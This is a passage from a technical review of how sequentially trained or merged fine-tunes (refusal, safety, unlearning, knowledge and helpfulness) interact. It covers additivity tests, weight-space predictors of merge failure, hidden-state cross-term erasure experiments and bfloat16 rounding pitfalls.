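| Sequence and model | Regression rate before | Regression rate after | Second defense's gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO then RMU, smaller Llama | 0.310 | −0.053 | 99.5% |
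| DPO then NPO, smaller Llama | 0.228 | −0.434 | 97.8% |
| DPO then NPO, smaller Gemma | 0.697 | 0.000 | 96.9% |
| CAT then NPO, larger Gemma | 0.222 | −0.439 | 100.0% |
| NPO then CAT, larger Qwen | 0.045 | 0.000 | 100.5% |
| Unbias then CAT, larger Qwen | 0.526 | −0.077 | 100.9% |

The repair worked in every case, but Meng and colleagues compared it only with ordinary sequential training. A penalty on random directions might also have helped by making the second update gentler. The repair acts during training, so a developer who merges finished fine-tunes can't apply it directly.

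### Can a rule predict which defenses conflict?

Training every combination takes a lot of compute, so *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) proposes a rule, Def\Con, that requires no training. Under this rule, two defenses conflict if the second overrides the first one's changes or removes a weakness that the first one relies on. For example, some watermarks are deliberate backdoors, so a later defense against backdoors would erase them.

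The rule predicts that two defenses acting at the same stage (on the training data, during training, or on the finished model) will conflict whenever the second makes global changes, such as retraining the whole model. It predicts that defenses at different stages will conflict only when the first relies on a weakness that the second removes. The rule had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on conflicting and on compatible pairs) of 90% on eight combinations from earlier studies and 86% on 30 new ones. A simpler rule, which treats two defenses as compatible if and only if they act at different stages, scored 40% and 36%.

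Def\Con, which Duddu and colleagues tested on image classifiers, is of little use for choosing among safety fine-tunes. Two fine-tunes that each retrain the whole model act at the same stage and make global changes, so Def\Con always predicts a conflict between them. In ConflictEval, 87 of the 144 sequences showed no conflict, even under a definition that counts very small losses as conflicts.

### Two kinds of refusal in both orders

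Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, combined two behaviors that look alike. Knowledge training teaches a model to decline questions it can't answer, and safety training teaches it to decline harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. They trained three models on each dataset alone, on both datasets in each order, and on the two mixed together. They call the mixed-data version "merged", although it combines training data rather than weights.

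The table shows refusal rates on harmful prompts from AdvBench and harmless prompts from XSTest. The predictions apply response additivity to the published scores:

| Model and prompts | Base | Knowledge alone | Safety alone | Predicted | Knowledge, then safety | Safety, then knowledge | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, harmful | 21.4% | 31.4% | 64.8% | 74.8% | 69.4% | 95.4% | 70.8% |
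| Qwen, harmful | 12.3% | 24.4% | 54.8% | 66.8% | 64.4% | 94.8% | 61.6% |
| Gemma, harmful | 57.1% | 70.0% | 70.2% | 83.1% | 72.7% | 91.5% | 64.8% |
| Llama, harmless | 26.4% | 59.6% | 12.4% | 45.6% | 15.2% | 74.8% | 16.0% |
| Qwen, harmless | 35.3% | 54.8% | 20.4% | 40.0% | 18.2% | 65.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma, harmless | 82.8% | 68.6% | 79.6% | 65.4% | 32.4% | 84.2% | 35.8% |

In every row, the models refused less than predicted when safety training came last and more than predicted when knowledge training came last. So on harmful prompts, the same two datasets are antagonistic in the first order and synergistic in the second. A merge of the two separate fine-tunes has only one score, so it can't match both sequences, and these results don't show which it would resemble. Joint training came much closer to the result with safety training last.

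The higher refusal rates came with a loss of mathematical ability in Llama, whose accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 65.5% to 35.3% when safety training came first. Accuracy rose slightly to 66.6% when knowledge training came first, so Son and colleagues used the knowledge-first models for the rest of their study. Gemma's scores also look odd. The original model refused 82.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts but only 78.0% of its harmful ones, so Gemma's rows should carry less weight than the others.

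### Forgetting can be additive

Researchers often describe a loss of earlier training as forgetting, but the loss may be only a side effect that the second round has on any model. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of goals in both orders and scored both goals after each round. Their reward margin measures how much more strongly a model prefers the better of two answers than the base model does. The base therefore scores zero, and response additivity predicts the sum of the two separate effects:

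| Goal scored (other goal) | Own training alone | Other training alone | Sum | Own, then other | Other, then own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (helpfulness) | 0.925 | −0.362 | 0.563 | 0.707 | 0.609 |
| Helpfulness (harmlessness) | 0.731 | −0.508 | 0.223 | 0.228 | 0.283 |
| Verbosity (coherence) | 4.048 | −0.363 | 3.685 | 3.776 | 3.780 |
| Coherence (verbosity) | 0.925 | −0.005 | 0.920 | 0.720 | 1.023 |

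Harmlessness training reduced the earlier helpfulness margin by 69%, from 0.731 to 0.228. The additive prediction is 0.223, so the separate effects of the two kinds of training account for a drop that could otherwise look like severe forgetting. By contrast, verbosity training had almost no effect on coherence by itself but lowered it by 0.205 when applied second, so that loss does depend on the earlier training. These margins come from the probabilities of prewritten answers, not from answers that the models wrote.

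Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, used a measure that takes account of the second training's own effect. Plaut trained four models to act more safely when using tools, then trained them to be more helpful, and repeated the experiment with three seeds. The measure is

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness alone)

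On average, 84% of the safety gain persisted. Whether this is antagonism depends on how much helpfulness training alone lowers safety. If it has no effect, response additivity predicts 100%. In a hypothetical case where safety training raises the score from 1.0 to 2.0 and helpfulness training alone lowers it from 1.0 to 0.8, response additivity predicts 1.0/1.2, or 83%, so 84% would be almost perfectly additive.

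## Can interference be predicted from the weights or explained inside the network?

Testing for an interaction takes at least four models and a large set of prompts. A measure calculated from the task vectors alone would take much less work, because a developer with twelve fine-tunes could screen all 66 pairs before building any merges. Researchers have tried many such measures. Some can flag merges that will fail badly, but none reliably predicts how far a pair of fine-tunes will depart from additivity. Measurements inside the network haven't settled the question either. In the most detailed study, removing the interaction from the activations of failed merges did not repair them.

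### Angle, sign and subspace

A common hypothesis is that two task vectors interfere when they overlap or change the same weights in opposite directions. Vectors at right angles (orthogonal vectors) should then combine cleanly. Researchers use three main measures to test this:

- Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors.
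- The sign-conflict rate is the share of weights that one vector raises and the other lowers, among the weights that both change.
- Subspace overlap compares the input directions to which each update responds most strongly. If the columns of V_A and V_B hold the top k directions for each update, the overlap is the sum of the squared entries of V_A′V_B, divided by k. It runs from 0 to 1.

Orthogonal weight changes can still have related effects. Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output. Vector A adds 1 to both weights, while B adds 1 to the first weight and subtracts 1 from the second. Their cosine is 0 and their subspaces don't overlap. But if the second input is zero, A and B change the output identically, and if the first input is zero, they cancel. According to *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026), the condition for avoiding interference depends on the inputs,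 and ordinary orthogonality is enough only when the inputs vary equally and independently in every direction.

The Taylor expansion gives another reason to doubt that the cosine predicts interference. The leading interaction term is ab(A′HB), while the cosine depends on A′B, so one can be zero when the other is large.

The merging operator can also make orthogonal changes affect each other. In *Orthogonal Yet Coupled*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split each task vector into two orthogonal parts and scaled up only one. TIES then merged the unchanged part differently because it picks signs from the whole vector. With plain addition, scaling one part doesn't affect how the other is merged.

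### How well do these measures predict merges?

Cosine similarity between task vectors varies little, which limits how well it can predict interference. *DivMerge* (2025) notes that it is typically close to zero. It was also close to zero for Choudhary and colleagues' refusal and sorting vectors, yet averaging the two vectors lost most of the sorting ability.

*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two earlier findings that seem to conflict. In one, raising the cosine while holding each model's performance fixed made the merge collapse. In the other, the cosine correlated only weakly with the gain from merging. Both could be true if a high cosine is harmful but small differences near zero have little effect. Vectors that point the same way also add up to a larger change, so over-scaling might partly explain the collapse.

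Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026), in *PermDoRA*, tested whether conflicting update directions cause interference by comparing two merging rules. They trained small add-on fine-tunes, called adapters, for separate subject areas on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, then merged two or three at a time. One rule averaged the updates as usual. The other averaged their directions and combined their lengths separately, which should reduce interference if conflicting directions cause it. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, merges of two adapters scored 0.53% under both rules with Llama, and 1.24% and 1.23% with Mistral.

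Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that angles only weakly predict how well adapters combine. However, the Llama merges answered only about one question in 190 correctly, so a floor effect could hide a real difference between the rules.

*Demystifying Mergeability* provides a better test, although on image classifiers. Its researchers fine-tuned two versions of CLIP on 20 tasks, merged all 190 pairs with five operators, and measured how much of the separate models' accuracy each merge kept. They combined 28 measures of each pair into one weighted score, then checked the score on pairs that included a task they had left out of the fitting. The correlations with the actual results were:

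| Operator | CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Averaging | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Task Singular Vectors | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| TIES | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| DARE | 0.60 | 0.68 |

A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about 20% of the variation between pairs, and a correlation of 0.70 accounts for about 49%. Correlations of this size are strong enough to help choose which pairs to test first, but too weak to replace testing.

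The most useful measures also varied by merge operator. The top five differed between addition and averaging, even though these operators differ only in the merge coefficient when combining two fine-tunes. A predictor that works at one coefficient may therefore fail at another.

The most consistent predictor was the distance between the two models' gradients, which show how each model's loss would respond to small changes in its weights. The researchers calculated it from only ten examples per task. Leaving out all the gradient measures lowered the average correlation by 0.15 on one version of CLIP and 0.13 on the other. Leaving out the five measures of task-vector geometry, including cosine, lowered it by only about 0.01. Greater overlap between the strongest input directions predicted better merges, contrary to the orthogonality hypothesis.

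None of this measures an interaction directly, because the accuracy a merge keeps also reflects the side effects of each fine-tune alone.

### Predicting only the worst failures

Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, set themselves an easier problem. They studied 22 merges of language models, of which 7 were destructive and 15 harmless. A merge counted as destructive if it scored more than 10 points below the base model on six general tests or had a perplexity above 100. They calculated this score from K task vectors of equal length:

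interference score = c × √(V/K)

Here c is the coefficient applied to the average of the vectors. V is the variance of each weight's change across the vectors, averaged over the weights. If A raises a weight by 0.5 and B lowers it by 0.2, the variance is 0.35², or about 0.12. Changes of +0.005 and −0.002 also have opposite signs, but their variance is 10,000 times smaller.

A threshold on this score flagged five of the seven destructive merges and none of the harmless ones. Lee and colleagues also predicted fourteen outcomes before evaluating the merges, and twelve were correct.

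Measures of sign conflict predicted damage in the wrong direction. Opposite signs accounted for 72% of the variance in a harmless merge of eight fine-tunes, the highest share of any merge. They accounted for only 1.3% when Lee and colleagues merged a coding model with its own instruction-tuned version, yet that merge was destructive. The total size of the updates separated destructive from harmless merges about as well as the variance did, so the variance score may work mainly because it measures size.

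Shrinking the update also prevented the damage. On the six tests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 68.0%, and a merge of its math and code versions averaged 49.5%. When Lee and colleagues shrank the merge's update to 2.2% of its original length, the average rose to 68.1%. But the shrunken merge is almost the same as the base model. Shrinking a safety merge's update this much would probably remove most of the refusal or honesty training too. Lee and colleagues did not measure safety behavior.

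Distance from the base can't be the whole explanation. The full math and code models scored 61.5% and 64.8%, even though each had moved at least twice as far from the base as the merge. A specialist may work at full strength but fail at partial strength, or the two updates may interact. Scoring each specialist alone at the merge's coefficient would help distinguish these explanations.

### Does mergeability belong to one update or to the pair?

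Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Will it Merge?* that whether an update survives merging depends mostly on the update itself. They collected 639 LoRA fine-tunes of Llama-3.2-3B, each of which corrected the base model's wrong answer to one factual question. They merged each fine-tune several times with random sets of others, typically 50 at once, and recorded how often the correction survived.

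Some corrections nearly always survived merging and others rarely did. Rahamim and colleagues then took the fine-tunes whose corrections had always survived and merged them with new partners. Those corrections survived at almost the same rate whether the partners' own corrections had usually survived earlier merges or usually been lost. The partners' survival rates still depended on how often their corrections had survived before.

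The best predictor of whether a correction survived was the gap between the probabilities the base model gave to its top answer and to the right answer. Corrections survived more often when this gap was small. The update's length and its largest singular value were almost unrelated to survival, with rank correlations of 0.10 and 0.09.

Much of this could be because merging weakens each fine-tune. Averaging one fine-tune with 50 others reduces it to about 2% of its strength, and an update that weak is enough only if the base model was already close to the right answer. The main experiments used KnOTS, an operator that aligns LoRA updates before merging them, but plain averaging gave mostly similar patterns. A fair control would apply each fine-tune alone at the same reduced strength.

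*Demystifying Mergeability* disputes this conclusion and finds that success also depends on the partner and the merge operator. The different designs may explain much of the disagreement, since merging with 50 random partners averages out any one partner's influence. Results from pairs are the closer comparison for a merge of one refusal vector and one honesty vector.

### Training adapters to be orthogonal

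Das and Roy (2026), in *Safe Context Switching for Agents in the Wild*, argue for orthogonality in a different setting, where adapters are used one after another on the same base model. Their system caches the model's internal results for earlier text, so traces of a math task can affect a later safety task.

They trained adapters for math, instruction following and truthful answering in that order. Each new adapter incurred a penalty if the directions in which it changed the model's activations overlapped with those of earlier adapters. The penalty is

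overlap penalty = 0.5 × (sum of the squared entries of P_new′P_old)

where P is the thin LoRA matrix that produces the adapter's output. The measured overlap between the math and truthfulness adapters fell from 1.29 to below 0.03.

Das and Roy then compared the model's next-token probabilities after a clean history with those after a history that contained the earlier tasks. Across four models with 7 to 14 billion weights, the average KL divergence between the two was 6.58 with ordinary LoRA training and 0.52 with the penalty.

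This doesn't contradict the studies of merging, because Das and Roy never merged the adapters. Their penalty also changes what each adapter learns, whereas the other studies measured the angles between finished updates. The KL result shows that earlier text had less influence, but not that the answers were safer. A developer could test the idea on merges by training an honesty vector with and without the penalty, merging each version with the same refusal vector, and comparing the interactions.

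### Following the interaction through the layers

In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, Chencheng Zhu, also the first author of the study of next-token predictions, looked for the interaction inside the merged network. Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B and three random seeds, with the same six tasks and training method as the next-token study.

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Zhu ran the same prompt through the base, the two single-vector controls and the merge, and compared their hidden states at the last token of the prompt:

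cross-term = h(AB) − h(A) − h(B) + h(base)

The cross-term is the usual interaction formula applied to every number in the hidden state. It is zero before the first layer. About 69% of the cross-term leaving each layer came from earlier layers, and each later layer amplified it by about 8%. Most of the interaction near the output therefore began earlier in the network.

Zhu also compared cosine similarity with the interaction ratio, the earlier study's measure of non-additivity. On nine pairs of tasks not used for fitting, the rank correlation was only 0.25. The total size of the cross-term correlated more strongly, at about 0.64, but with only nine pairs this was not statistically significant. Zhu and colleagues had called interference "coarsely predictable", and these results don't show that it can be predicted more precisely.

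### Erasing the cross-term

To see what the cross-term does, Zhu subtracted it from the merged model's hidden state at one layer and let the remaining layers run normally. This makes the hidden state exactly additive at that point. The controls changed the hidden state by the same distance in other directions. The table gives the average effect for the code+safety merge on code prompts, over five layers and three seeds:

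| Change to the hidden state | Change in the interaction ratio |
|---|---|
| Subtract the cross-term | −2.5 points |
| Use the additive prediction for a different pair of tasks | +2.9 points |
| Combine the right models with the wrong signs | +4.2 points |
| Use the correction from a different prompt | +1.2 points |
| Move in a random direction | +0.6 points |

Only subtracting the cross-term reduced the interaction, by about 19%. The effect depended heavily on the layer. After erasure at layer 3 or 8 of 28, the remaining layers rebuilt the cross-term almost completely, so the output hardly changed. Erasure at layer 25 removed 56% of the interaction. In the scaled-down experiments on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B, this was also the only direction whose erasure reduced the interaction.

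### A warning about rounding

Many language models run in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. A cross-term is a small number calculated by adding and subtracting four nearly equal numbers, so the rounding error can be larger than the cross-term itself. In a constructed example, one entry of the hidden state is 1.000 in the base, 1.010 with A, 1.010 with B and 1.021 in the merge, so the true cross-term is 0.001. Bfloat16 rounds these values to 1, 1.0078, 1.0078 and 1.0234, which give a cross-term of 0.0078, almost eight times the true value.

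Zhu found the same problem in real models. When Zhu recalculated in float32, which is more precise than bfloat16, the cross-term that each layer newly created shrank to between 14% and 23% of its bfloat16 size. In bfloat16, every pair of tasks seemed to create about the same amount, but in float32, code+safety created 1.8 to 1.9 times as much as code+math. Testers who compare activations or logits should therefore calculate in float32. Pass-or-fail results avoid the problem because they don't involve this subtraction of tiny differences.

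### Failed merges stay broken

The erasure experiments above used merges that still worked. To study failure, Zhu added all six task vectors at a coefficient of 1.5. The code vector alone scored about 0.9 on simple code tests, but the merge scored 0.40, 0.19 and 0.67 with the three seeds.

Erasing the cross-term near the output left all three scores exactly unchanged. That test is weak because Zhu erased the cross-term only at the last token of the prompt, and the model creates a new one with every token it writes. Zhu therefore repeated the erasure at every token of the prompt and the answer, which made the merge additive at the chosen layers but did not repair it. The scores were then between 0.25 and 0.39, better than before with one seed and worse with two.

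Zhu lowered Qwen2.5-7B's performance by adding three vectors at a coefficient of 2. A one-time erasure recovered at most 4% of the loss.

Zhu concludes that the separate changes made by the task vectors cause the collapse, and that the cross-term merely accompanies it. The results of reducing the coefficient support this. On the 7B model, the average loss on code tests fell from 30.2% at a coefficient of 2 to 14.7% at 1.5 and 10.5% at 1. But changing the coefficient also changes the interaction, so the erasure experiments are stronger evidence.

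Removing only a quarter of the cross-term at every token raised the code score with all three seeds, by 0.24, 0.10 and 0.01. It also made the merge less likely to produce the code fine-tune's reference answers, and Zhu has no explanation for why both happened. It is therefore safer to conclude that fully erasing the cross-term doesn't repair the merge than that the cross-term plays no part in the interference.

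Zhu recorded 81 predictions before collecting the relevant data and reported the many that failed, which makes selective reporting less of a concern. Still, the explanation of collapse rests on one author's experiments with LoRA fine-tunes of two fairly small models from the same family. On the 7B model, only one of three seeds met Zhu's definition of collapse. Zhu tested the failed merges on code and math and makes no claims about safety behavior.

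### A large interaction in a good merge

The same experiments show why a high interaction score is a poor warning sign. Zhu merged the six vectors at a coefficient of 1.5 with four operators, including one that only trims small entries:

| Operator | Code score | Interaction ratio | Distance from the fine-tunes' hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | 0.84 | 0.93 | 26.7 |
| Trimming only | 0.73 | 0.77 | 31.2 |
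| Addition | 0.42 | 0.64 | 38.1 |
| DARE | 0.18 | 0.68 | 44.7 |

The best merge had the highest interaction ratio. This ranking depends partly on Zhu's use of separate controls for each operator. When Zhu used one shared additive prediction instead, the four ratios differed by less than 0.02 and were not useful for judging quality. On the 7B model, the ratio ranked the operators correctly in seven of nine settings, but its values were nearly equal where the damage was greatest. In the worst-damaged merges, the distance between the merge's hidden states and those of the separate fine-tunes ranked the operators correctly on both models.

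The number of tasks matters as well. Zhu reports that, with a fixed instruction template and a coefficient of 1, the absolute interaction grew 111-fold when the number of merged tasks rose from two to six, while the merged model's distance from the base model stayed within 1%. The interaction ratio rose about 250-fold, from 0.0033 to 0.82. With an unchanged denominator, the interaction and the ratio should have grown by the same factor, so the two figures presumably come from different averages.

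Pairwise interactions alone could produce such rapid growth. Two vectors form one pair, while six form 15. The absolute interaction is a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which grows roughly with the square of a small departure from additivity. The divergence would therefore grow about 225-fold if all 15 pairs shifted the output by an equal amount in the same direction, and about 15-fold if those equal shifts were in unrelated directions.

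The code scores changed much less. The average loss was 5.6 points with two vectors, 3.2 with four and 12.0 with six. A tester relying on the interaction ratio would have expected a much larger loss with six.

### Finding the cause of a bad merge

When a merge fails, a tester should first check the single-vector controls. If the refusal vector alone makes the model incoherent at the merge's coefficient, the honesty vector isn't the cause, and a lower coefficient may fix the problem. Weight-space scores and cross-terms can't replace this check.

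If every control works and the merge still fails, the failure rates will show antagonism, but the cause may be a threshold rather than an interaction in the hidden states. For example, six task vectors that each raise some internal quantity by 1 are harmless alone, but together they exceed a limit of 5. There would be no cross-term to erase, so the tester would have to reduce the coefficients, trim the vectors or leave one out, then score the new merge and its controls again.
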